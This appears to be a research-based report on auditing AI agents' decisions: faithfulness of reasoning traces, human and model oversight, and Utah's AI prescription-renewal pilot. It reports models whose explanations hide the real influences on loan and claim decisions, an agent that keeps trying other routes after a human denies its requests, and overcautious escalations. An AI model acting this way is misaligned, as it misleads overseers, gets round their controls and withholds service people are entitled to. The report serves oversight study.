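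The log is less helpful if the agent refuses the claim because of "knee pain for some years". It shows that the agent read the surgeon's report, the claim form and the policy before it sent the letter, but not which words in those documents led it to refuse the claim.

A model's reasoning trace may not show everything that influenced its decision. The model predicts the trace word by word, like any other text, from the claim file and the trace so far. The trace can therefore influence the decision, but so can a detail in the file that never appears in the trace. Several suppliers also give customers only a summary of the trace, which may leave out more.

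The cause of a decision is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. A detail is a cause if changing it, and nothing else, would change the decision. Models can give different answers to the same input, so in practice a tester runs each version many times and compares how often the model refuses. A trace is *faithful* if it reports the factors that actually influenced the output. (Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A faithful trace can describe a bad reason, and a model can reach the right decision for reasons it doesn't report.)

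Financial regulators already advise firms to record both an agent's actions and its reasoning, but keeping a trace doesn't make it faithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness with a hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It sees the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it.
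4. A person or another model reads the trace and judges whether it mentions the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the trace does so.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a black square as one of its hints. The prompt began with several easy questions that had the square next to the right answer, then ended with a question that had it next to an answer that might be wrong. The best non-reasoning model mentioned the square in only 3% of the cases where it switched to the marked answer. Reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google did so in 17%, 25% and 35% of such cases.

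The best-known results from 2025 come from Yanda Chen and colleagues, who tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions with and without the six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did. The models were least likely to mention a hint when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%) or one that the user favoured (53.9%). An AI agent in insurance could encounter both, for example as an earlier refusal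 on file or a customer's view of what the policy covers.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. If an insurer kept the agent's final explanation but deleted the trace, an auditor would therefore lose much of the evidence.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to classify the traces. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A rise from 39% in one study to 50% in another could therefore be due to the method alone. The hints are also artificial, and a lender will want to know about influences that nobody planted.

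### Changing one detail of an application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary details instead of hints. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, decided on invented loan applications, job candidates and university applicants. For each detail, the researchers had a language model write two versions of an application that differed only in that detail, then compared the decisions. They reported a detail as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions in one direction and the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

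Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, giving financial reasons both times. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one reasoning trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either trace would look reasonable to an auditor who saw it alone.

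A single pair of applications is weak evidence, because Claude answered each version only once and might have changed its answer anyway. The pattern across 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but when its decision changed between versions, it gave religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

Other influences that the models' reasoning didn't mention shifted loan approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applicants with good English 4.8 points more often, and those who wrote formally 4.4 points more often. Some of these findings are tentative, since about a third of the effects across the three tasks had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. An edit can also change more than the tester intends. A first name changed to suggest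 a different sex may also suggest a different age or social class.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models that are no longer the leading ones, so these effects may differ in size for an agent a bank would buy today. Their method still applies to such an agent, because it requires only the ability to run the model.

Medicine has less evidence of this kind. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests. It recommends experiments with altered cases alongside any scoring of the written reasoning. One test, MamaBench, pairs patient descriptions that differ in a single fact, which changes the correct diagnosis. In another, researchers delete a reasoning step and check whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the step may have been unnecessary, or the rest of the text may contain the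 same information.

### A refusal that depends on grammar

Suppose the policyholder with "knee pain for some years" describes her injury in imperfect English. The agent refuses her claim, and its trace cites the surgeon's remark and the exclusion for earlier conditions. An auditor corrects the grammar on the claim form, leaves every fact as it was and runs each version 30 times. The results, which are invented, look like this:

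| | Original wording | Corrected grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Refusals whose trace cites the earlier pain | 24 of 24 | 9 of 9 |
| Refusals whose trace mentions her English | 0 of 24 | 0 of 9 |

The refusal rate falls by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The claimant's grammar has no bearing on what the policy covers, but it often affects whether she gets her $6,480. The reason in the refusal letter is the same every time.

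The surgeon's remark may also be a cause, since the agent might never refuse the claim if the auditor deleted it. But the remark can't explain why the agent refuses her claim and pays a customer with the same medical history and better English. The agent should have escalated both claims, because the evidence left room for either decision. In such cases, an irrelevant detail can more easily change the decision, and the model can write a plausible justification for either one.

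To find out whether the problem goes beyond one customer, the auditor can run 1,000 different claims once in each version. Suppose the agent refuses 60 claims only in the original wording and 20 only with corrected grammar. Random variation would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, calculates

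(b − c)² / (b + c).

Here the result is 1,600/80 = 20, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The grammar adds a net 40 refusals per 1,000 claims, or 4 percentage points. With counts of 45 and 35, the result would be only 1.25, which chance could easily produce.

Each record tells the auditor something different:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
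| Action log | Which documents and policy version the agent used, what the tools returned, and what it did | Which facts influenced the decision |
| Reasoning trace | Misreadings, wrong rules and reasons that the model wrote down | Whether those reasons were decisive, or whether something else mattered |
| Test with altered inputs | Whether a chosen detail changes the decision, and how often | The effect of details that nobody tested |

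### Are traces still useful evidence?

The best case for traces is that they help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgments and explain them. One task, for example, was to predict from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar profile, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

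(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 30% of the error. This reduction ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and the conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that it contains some information unavailable from outside the model.

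Some evidence also suggests that models use their written steps to reach their answers. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaced a model's internal activations at one written step with those from a version in which the step had a different result. If the final answer changes to match the new result, the model was using that step. This happened more consistently in the more capable of two models, while the weaker model's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder.

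The opposing view is that a trace can make a wrong decision look sound. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them wrongly predicted the next answer. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma about a car that can't stop, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

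Explanations may also be least helpful for unexpected decisions, which auditors most want to understand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour in replies to ordinary prompts and found that models' explanations did not help others predict what the models would do. In one case, a small reasoning model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first, and in its trace it attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

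The two studies probably disagree because they examined different behaviour. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a few standard facts, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for oddities in longer, messier text. A claims file contains some standard facts and some messy text. The insurer could reasonably use traces to learn how its agent handles typical claims, but should not treat a trace as proof that a particular refusal was sound.

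The weight a trace deserves also depends on its contents. If the model writes that the physiotherapy cap is $400, the auditor can look up the cap and find the error. A trace that doesn't mention the customer's English is only weak evidence that her English had no effect. Even an explicit denial proves little. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, often remarked on loan applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant, but only a test could show whether they affected its decisions.

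Training models to explain themselves hasn't solved the problem so far. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on explanations backed by experiments. The new explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

### Testing the reasons before sending the letter

A lender can use altered inputs to check the reasons for a single refusal. Suppose an agent refuses a loan, and its trace names high debt and a short time in the current job. The lender changes one fact at a time and runs each version 30 times, with these invented results:

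| Change to the application | Approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 30 |
| Debt payments cut from 45% to 30% of income | 25 of 30 |
| Time in job raised from 8 months to 5 years | 3 of 30 |
| Address moved to another district | 14 of 30 |

The test supports debt as a principal reason, but not time in the job, although the model named it. It also shows that the address affects the decision, even though it does not appear in the trace. The lender should withdraw the decision and investigate rather than just add "address" to the letter, because the agent may be using the district as a stand-in for race or national origin.

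Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause. If the applicant has both high debt and a recent bankruptcy, and either is enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so both appear irrelevant. The lender therefore has to test combinations too. Testing all 31 combinations of five facts would take 930 runs at 30 runs each, but testing the facts singly and in pairs takes only 450.

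The experiment's cost is modest for important decisions. Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole process by having a model propose and run 5 to 15 changes, for about $1 to $2 per investigation, though long claims files would cost more. They also tried to predict the results with three tools that use a model's internal activations, but none did better than reading the transcript alone, so these tools cannot yet replace the experiment.

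The main weakness is that someone has to think of the right detail to test. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the details, and this uncovered influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as formal writing. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants, their method found 34 of 40 such biases. An insurer can't assume that the method would find naturally occurring biases as often.

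A lender can avoid part of the problem if the model only extracts facts such as debt and income, and an ordinary program applies the lending rules. The program's log then shows which rule caused a refusal.

For decisions the model still makes, the log has to contain enough to repeat them: the exact input, the instructions, the tool results, the settings and the model version. Even then, an auditor can't rerun a refusal from three years ago if the supplier has withdrawn that version. The insurer should therefore test a sample of refusals while the model is still in use, and keep the results with the claims.

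## Does human review catch what the model misses?

People catch some of the errors a model misses, but probably fewer than most approval procedures assume. In experiments, professionals who saw wrong AI advice often adopted it, and people who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved many bad ones. Reviewers do better when something directs them to doubtful cases, and worse when they have to approve hundreds of routine ones.

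### A person as a verifier

Firms that don't trust a model to check itself usually rely on human approval instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

A claims handler who approves an agent's decisions is a verifier, so she has a catch rate and a false alarm rate, as a model verifier does. Her approval adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the agent or copies them from it.

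*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. A handler with this bias may read the whole file and still conclude that "knee pain for some years" justifies a refusal, because she read the agent's conclusion first. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a recommendation without properly reviewing it, as when a handler never opens the file.

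### Doctors who see wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
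|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real clinic.

Errors in a language model's advice can mislead doctors even when they have been trained in AI and are free to ignore the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's advice. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group with the flawed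 advice scored significantly lower.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. Researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice on three of six cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate the model usually was and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues.

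Doctors can also make the same mistake as a model without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain conducted 260 simulated consultations on difficult cases. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant also ran during the unaided consultations, but the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if the doctor hadn't seen it and 55.8% if the doctor had.

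The 17-point difference could be due to chance. But the 38.8% shows that hard cases can mislead people and models in the same way, so a human reviewer's errors aren't fully independent of the model's, even without automation bias.

Evidence from real clinical work is more encouraging, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a statistical comparison found no sign that physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show how many wrong assessments they would have caught. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in.

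Omissions may be harder for reviewers to catch than errors in what the model wrote. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, explains that the reviewer has to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there. A claims handler would probably notice a payment for an operation that never took place more easily than the agent's failure to apply an exception to an exclusion.

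### Lending staff who overrule a model

In finance, reviewers can do as much harm by overruling good recommendations as by accepting bad ones. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu about a field experiment with loan evaluators. The algorithm was already very accurate, so excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could also see the main factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree much more often than the others, but they chose better cases in which to disagree, particularly those where the factors contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

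A lender can't assume the same benefit from a language model's written reasoning, which may leave out what actually influenced the decision.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that let an AI system decide alone on small-business loans from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back loan officers because the system was refusing too many applicants. An officer reads the system's report, meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with what the system's recommended terms would have earned.

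The officers did better than the system in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, when the case was complex and, to a smaller extent, when they were busy or tired. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans the officers stopped. The lender also gained business, since the system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved.

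Human review doesn't reliably remove discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received recommendations from a system that used gender and nationality, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others received recommendations from a system that ignored both. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and some overrode the fairer one in line with their own preferences.

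Human involvement may reassure people without improving decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

### Approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the actions that overreached.

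Software developers did much worse in a test by Anthropic, stopping only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software company's blog. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic alternative, so an insurer should test its own staff before relying on these figures.

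According to the same account, users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully than single requests, but they may also reject a plan just because they want something else. A claims handler might likewise do better with a one-page summary of how the agent proposes to settle a claim than with twenty separate requests.

Seeing an agent fail seems to make people more careful, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no error message. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect also often expressed high confidence afterward.

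Better displays don't necessarily make human review more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An insurer therefore can't judge a review process by how confident its handlers feel.

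### How many cases can one person review?

Careful review takes time. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-written note. The table shows how many people an insurer would need to review 1,000 claims a day, if each works seven and a half hours without a break:

| Kind of review | Time per claim | Claims per hour | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
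| A glance at the agent's summary | 30 seconds | 120 | 1.1 |
| A check as long as editing a clinical note | 4.5 minutes | 13 | 10 |
| A conversation as long as the Chinese lender's | 30 minutes | 2 | 67 |

If people had to approve each of the agent's twenty steps, the insurer would need about 22 people even at 30 seconds per step, and 200 at 4.5 minutes.

Agents with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 claims a day, the first would need 96 more reviews than the second, which is about one handler's daily work at 4.5 minutes per review.

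Attention also drops when errors are rare. People are more likely to miss a target if they seldom encounter one, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. A handler who checks 100 claims a day encounters ten errors daily if the agent gets 10% wrong, but only about one every two weeks if it gets 0.1% wrong.

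A more accurate agent can therefore make its reviewer less likely to catch errors. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the handler's catch rate falls from 70% to 30% because she has stopped expecting errors. Errors that get past her then fall from 1.5% to 0.7% of all claims. The agent makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that reach customers falls by only about half. The effect also suggests that experiments in which 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong may overestimate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work.

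The insurer can plant claims with known errors among the real ones and use software to block payments on the planted claims. Handlers then see errors more often, and the insurer can measure each handler's catch rate, which it couldn't learn from approvals alone.

Too many requests can also make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. In its model of fatigue, the second reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful action near the end of the list. This result was not tested on people, but it agrees with the decline Anthropic measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a related security risk, in which attackers deliberately wear reviewers down. For example, a fraudster might send an insurer many harmless claims that need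 approval, followed by a false one.

Over months, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get at stepping in when they must, which Lisanne Bainbridge called the *irony of automation* in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their professional skills. An insurer could have each handler settle some claims from scratch every week.

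### What banks and regulators have concluded

Financial firms have begun to question case-by-case review. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three private roundtables, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest international banks and one with insurers. Participants described human-in-the-loop as "challenged" by agents, according to a summary published in February (Bank of England, 2026). Several also expected their traditional way of validating models to become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting what those systems can do.

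Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The summary doesn't name the speakers or explain why they thought AI agents challenged human-in-the-loop oversight. The firms also had a commercial interest in reducing manual review.

The Bank's advisory group of industry and academic experts raised similar concerns. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members thought that human-in-the-loop review might come under more strain as firms moved agents from back-office work to markets. One member expected that errors could become hard to detect from a system's outputs, so firms might have to monitor its components in real time. In the June minutes, members observed that firms widely use human-in-the-loop review but that it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested *wargaming*, in which a firm simulates unexpected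 events and studies how its systems respond.

Officials were moving in the same direction. In the May comments that Alexander reported, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board put overall accountability ahead of having a person in the loop. On 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her speech *Agents of change* that human involvement in every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) described this for Reuters as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

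The Board's final guidance in October still called for human approval in risky cases. This is compatible with Breeden's view, since she objected to relying on a person for every action. The remaining disagreement is about which cases need a person and what should protect customers in the rest.

### Reviewing a sample

An insurer can let the agent decide and have people review a sample of the claims afterwards. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) for errors. The physicians could still edit the drafts, so the sample only measured the AI's quality and did not replace their own review.

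A handler who has fewer claims to read can spend longer on each. She can also decide the claim before she sees the agent's answer, which avoids *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The sample should be random, because handlers who choose their own claims may avoid the long ones.

Sampling works best for errors that the agent repeats. If a share *q* of claims contains the same fault and the handler recognises it with probability *c*, the chance that a sample of *n* claims reveals it at least once is

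1 − (1 − qc)^n.

If a fault affects 2% of claims and reviewers catch it in half of the affected claims they check, a sample of 100 claims will reveal the fault 63% of the time, and a sample of 500 more than 99% of the time. The insurer can then reopen every claim with the same fault.

The objection is that sampling does not help a customer whose claim falls outside the sample, unless her problem is part of a pattern. The review also comes too late if she has already missed an operation.

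### Approval for irreversible or large actions

Another option is to require approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, so that reviewers get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether an action is reversible and asking for extra confirmation if it isn't.

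Suppose the agent proposes to refuse 50 of the day's 1,000 claims and pay the other 950. The insurer could have a person approve every refusal and check a random 5% of the payments afterwards. That makes about 98 reviews, which one handler could do in a day at 4.5 minutes each.

Deciding in advance which actions matter is difficult. Yan had one group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something: always allow, ask each time or never allow. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to answer an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action. They also let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, mostly by approving them when asked. An insurer should therefore set the rules centrally and test them instead of having each handler write their own.

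An agent may also find a way around a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* reported denying several requests from an agent, which kept trying other approaches. If a handler rejects a payment of $12,000, for example, the agent might try two payments of $6,000. The software that enforces the payment limit should add up all payments on the same claim.

### Models that monitor models

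A monitoring model can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. A full comparison with human reviewers would also need the share of safe commands that the monitor and the reviewers each blocked.

Model monitors don't always catch more than people do. In Yan's experiment, automatic review by a model blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions, while people who had to approve each action blocked about 60%. It is also easier to recognise a command that deletes files than a refusal that misreads a surgeon's report.

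The main worry is that a monitor may make the same errors as the model it checks, since related models often share errors. Choosing a different supplier may not remove the problem. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group warned in February that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause linked failures even when the underlying models differ. According to the June minutes, some errors may also spread slowly across firms and become visible only when someone compares their results.

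People can cover part of this gap by reviewing some of the cases the monitor doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 if it flagged all of them. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, the numbers rose to 25 and 27. The combined approach depended less on how many errors the AI flagged, although a simulation can't show how well tired staff would carry it out.

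### A right of appeal

Gaudeul and colleagues also list review on appeal as a form of human oversight. A customer who appeals has a strong reason to look for the mistake and can provide information that no internal reviewer has, such as the earlier doctor's letter. Appeals also concentrate staff time on disputed decisions.

But an appeal helps only people who make one. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 100 claims, 20 of those customers appeal and the insurer corrects 16 of the refusals. Appeals then catch 16% of the wrongful refusals, even though 80% of the appeals succeed. Customers who are ill, have little money or don't read the language well may be least likely to appeal. Few people will report an overpayment, and a customer underpaid by $160 may never notice.

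The person who hears the appeal should therefore consider the claim without starting from the agent's refusal. For payments made by agents, even the basic arrangements are unsettled. The main questions Breeden listed for regulators and the industry include how to resolve disputes and who is liable for an erroneous or fraudulent transaction.

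## How much evidence is enough to remove the human check?

The more harm a wrong decision can do, the more evidence an organisation needs before it stops approving decisions in advance. For rare but serious harms, it needs far more cases than current trials plan to review. If experts check 250 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. Test results also go out of date when the model or its cases change, so the organisation has to keep testing and decide beforehand when to bring back the human check.

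### An agent that renews prescriptions

Many people take the same medicine for years, and a clinician has to renew the prescription from time to time. In Utah, an agent made by the company Doctronic now does most of the work on some of these renewals. State law normally reserves the decision for licensed clinicians, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator responsible for that rule agrees. These suspensions are meant to produce evidence on whether the rule should change.

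The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
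2. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines.
5. It recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

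The agent must escalate if the records conflict, for example if Surescripts holds a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

The agent can only renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, from blood pressure tablets to antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was evidently incomplete, because the memorandum also proposes requiring current laboratory results before the agent renews certain blood thinners.

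The agreement removes the human check in stages:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Review every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agent therefore makes autonomous decisions from phase 2 on. A physician's name still appears on every renewal. Under the agreement, the state cannot discipline that physician merely for being named, but patients can still sue.

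Utah changed the number of cases physicians must approve, so news reports of 250 in total and of 250 for each kind of drug have both been correct. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. If the groups follow those classes, the minimum has risen from 250 prescriptions to at least 2,250.

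### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because the patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects, or have started another drug that interacts with the first. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

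The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the physician's approval is the main reason not to suspend the pilot, and it ends when phase 2 begins.

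Other critics also focused on the later phases. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, noted that pre-launch evidence was limited and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. It added that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

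The state did set up a working group with the board, start an independent review of the data, and remove butalbital (used for headaches) and flecainide (used to control heart rhythm) from the list of drugs. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also cover pilots added in the autumn, include no announcement of an extension or a move to phase 2. The Doctronic pilot's published results as of December 2026 come from phase 1, so they include no autonomous decisions.

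### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed a new laboratory test. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overcautious.

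Some reports give the agreement rate as 97%, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains why this differs from the state's data sheet. The first physician approved 91% of the recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually found the renewal appropriate, which brought the share approved by at least one of them to 97%.

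The 91% is the fairer figure, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned and so could only raise the rate. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned 9, and the second agreed with about 3 of those objections. If the second had reviewed all 100 and been equally strict, they would also have questioned 9, including about 6 that the first had approved. Only about 85 renewals would then have had approval from both physicians.

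The physicians who did the reviewing worked for Doctronic, whose product they were judging, and reviewers often accept a recommendation they have already seen. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide each case before they see the agent's answer.

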